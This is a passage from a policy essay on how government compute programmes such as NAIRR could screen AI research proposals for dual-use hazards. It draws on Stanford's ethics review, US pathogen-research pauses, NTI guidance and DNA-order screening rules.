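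Screening can't reliably stop a determined attacker with a small project and some money. Few such people would apply anyway, because they would have to give a public official their name, employer and research plan. Most hazardous proposals would come from honest researchers who haven't thought through how others might use their results. Reviewers can suggest safeguards, and many of these researchers would agree to them. If a programme refuses them outright, the well-funded ones can rent chips and continue without any conditions, while the others have to give up. This is another reason to approve most of the difficult cases with conditions.

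A government may also have good reason not to fund a dangerous project, even one it can't prevent. But refusing would improve safety much more if private cloud providers asked similar questions. That would go further than the identity checks in most proposals for these providers.

### How often academic projects turn out to be dangerous

Nobody appears to have published a count of hazardous projects on public machines. The MalInstructCoder study and the AI-designed viruses are examples of research that could be misused, but they can't show how common such work is, and neither is known to have caused harm.

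The closest thing to a systematic check is an ethics review of 41 AI proposals that Bernstein and colleagues ran at Stanford University. The problems reviewers raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups, data that left people out, and failure to involve those the research would affect. But a broad ethics review can count a surveillance tool as dual use, so this doesn't mean many of the projects could have helped someone build a weapon.

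Claims that academic projects are mostly harmless or often dangerous are largely guesses, but NSF could get a better estimate with about 270 hours of work. NAIRR publishes an abstract for each of its projects, more than 800 so far. Two specialists could each spend ten minutes on every abstract and mark the projects they would have wanted to examine more closely. If they marked one or two, a light questionnaire would be enough. If they marked 40, NSF would have a strong case for employing permanent reviewers.

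### What happened when other funders acted as checkpoints

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is a close parallel because it covered AI research and the university controlled funding that researchers wanted. Applicants submitted a short statement about their project's risks to society, with a plan for reducing them. The funding programme judged scientific merit first. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy then read the successful proposals, and the programme released no money until the panel had finished its review.

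About 16 of the 41 proposals went back to the researchers for at least one round of discussion, including all the large proposals and 29% of the smaller ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Some wanted more guidance on how to think about ethics.

This is good evidence that a funder can change AI projects early without turning researchers against the process. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it covers one university's first year and relies on researchers' own accounts, and nobody measured whether the changes prevented harm. The panel also raised a wide range of problems, which suggests that a compute programme should keep hazard questions separate from general ethics. Otherwise, reviewers may spend most of their time on other subjects.

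Biology shows what can happen with broader rules and less preparation. US agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, showing that a funder can stop research, but there is no public evidence that the pauses prevented an accident. According to 虎嗅网, the 2026 policy seems to cover all pathogens, not just listed ones that could cause a pandemic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy's purpose was to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

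NTI's guidance is more selective. A funder asks a few quick questions about pathogens and planned changes to them, and only proposals that raise a concern get a detailed assessment. The researchers must then show, among other things, that no safer study could achieve the same public health aim. They also need a plan to pause work and tell the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. A compute programme could copy that last requirement almost word for word. But the screening questions don't yet suit AI, since NTI is still developing its guidance for purely computational work and has promised a separate framework for AI-enabled biological design.

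The US policy on DNA orders doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so it has no results yet, but compute programmes can still learn from its design. It applies to government-funded buyers, which gives suppliers that want their business a reason to start screening. India, Britain and the US all pay for time on commercial clouds or accept donated credits, and they could require the cloud companies to ask publicly funded users a few hazard questions. This would cover only a small part of the cloud market, but once a company had trained staff to ask the questions, it could ask its other customers too at little extra cost.
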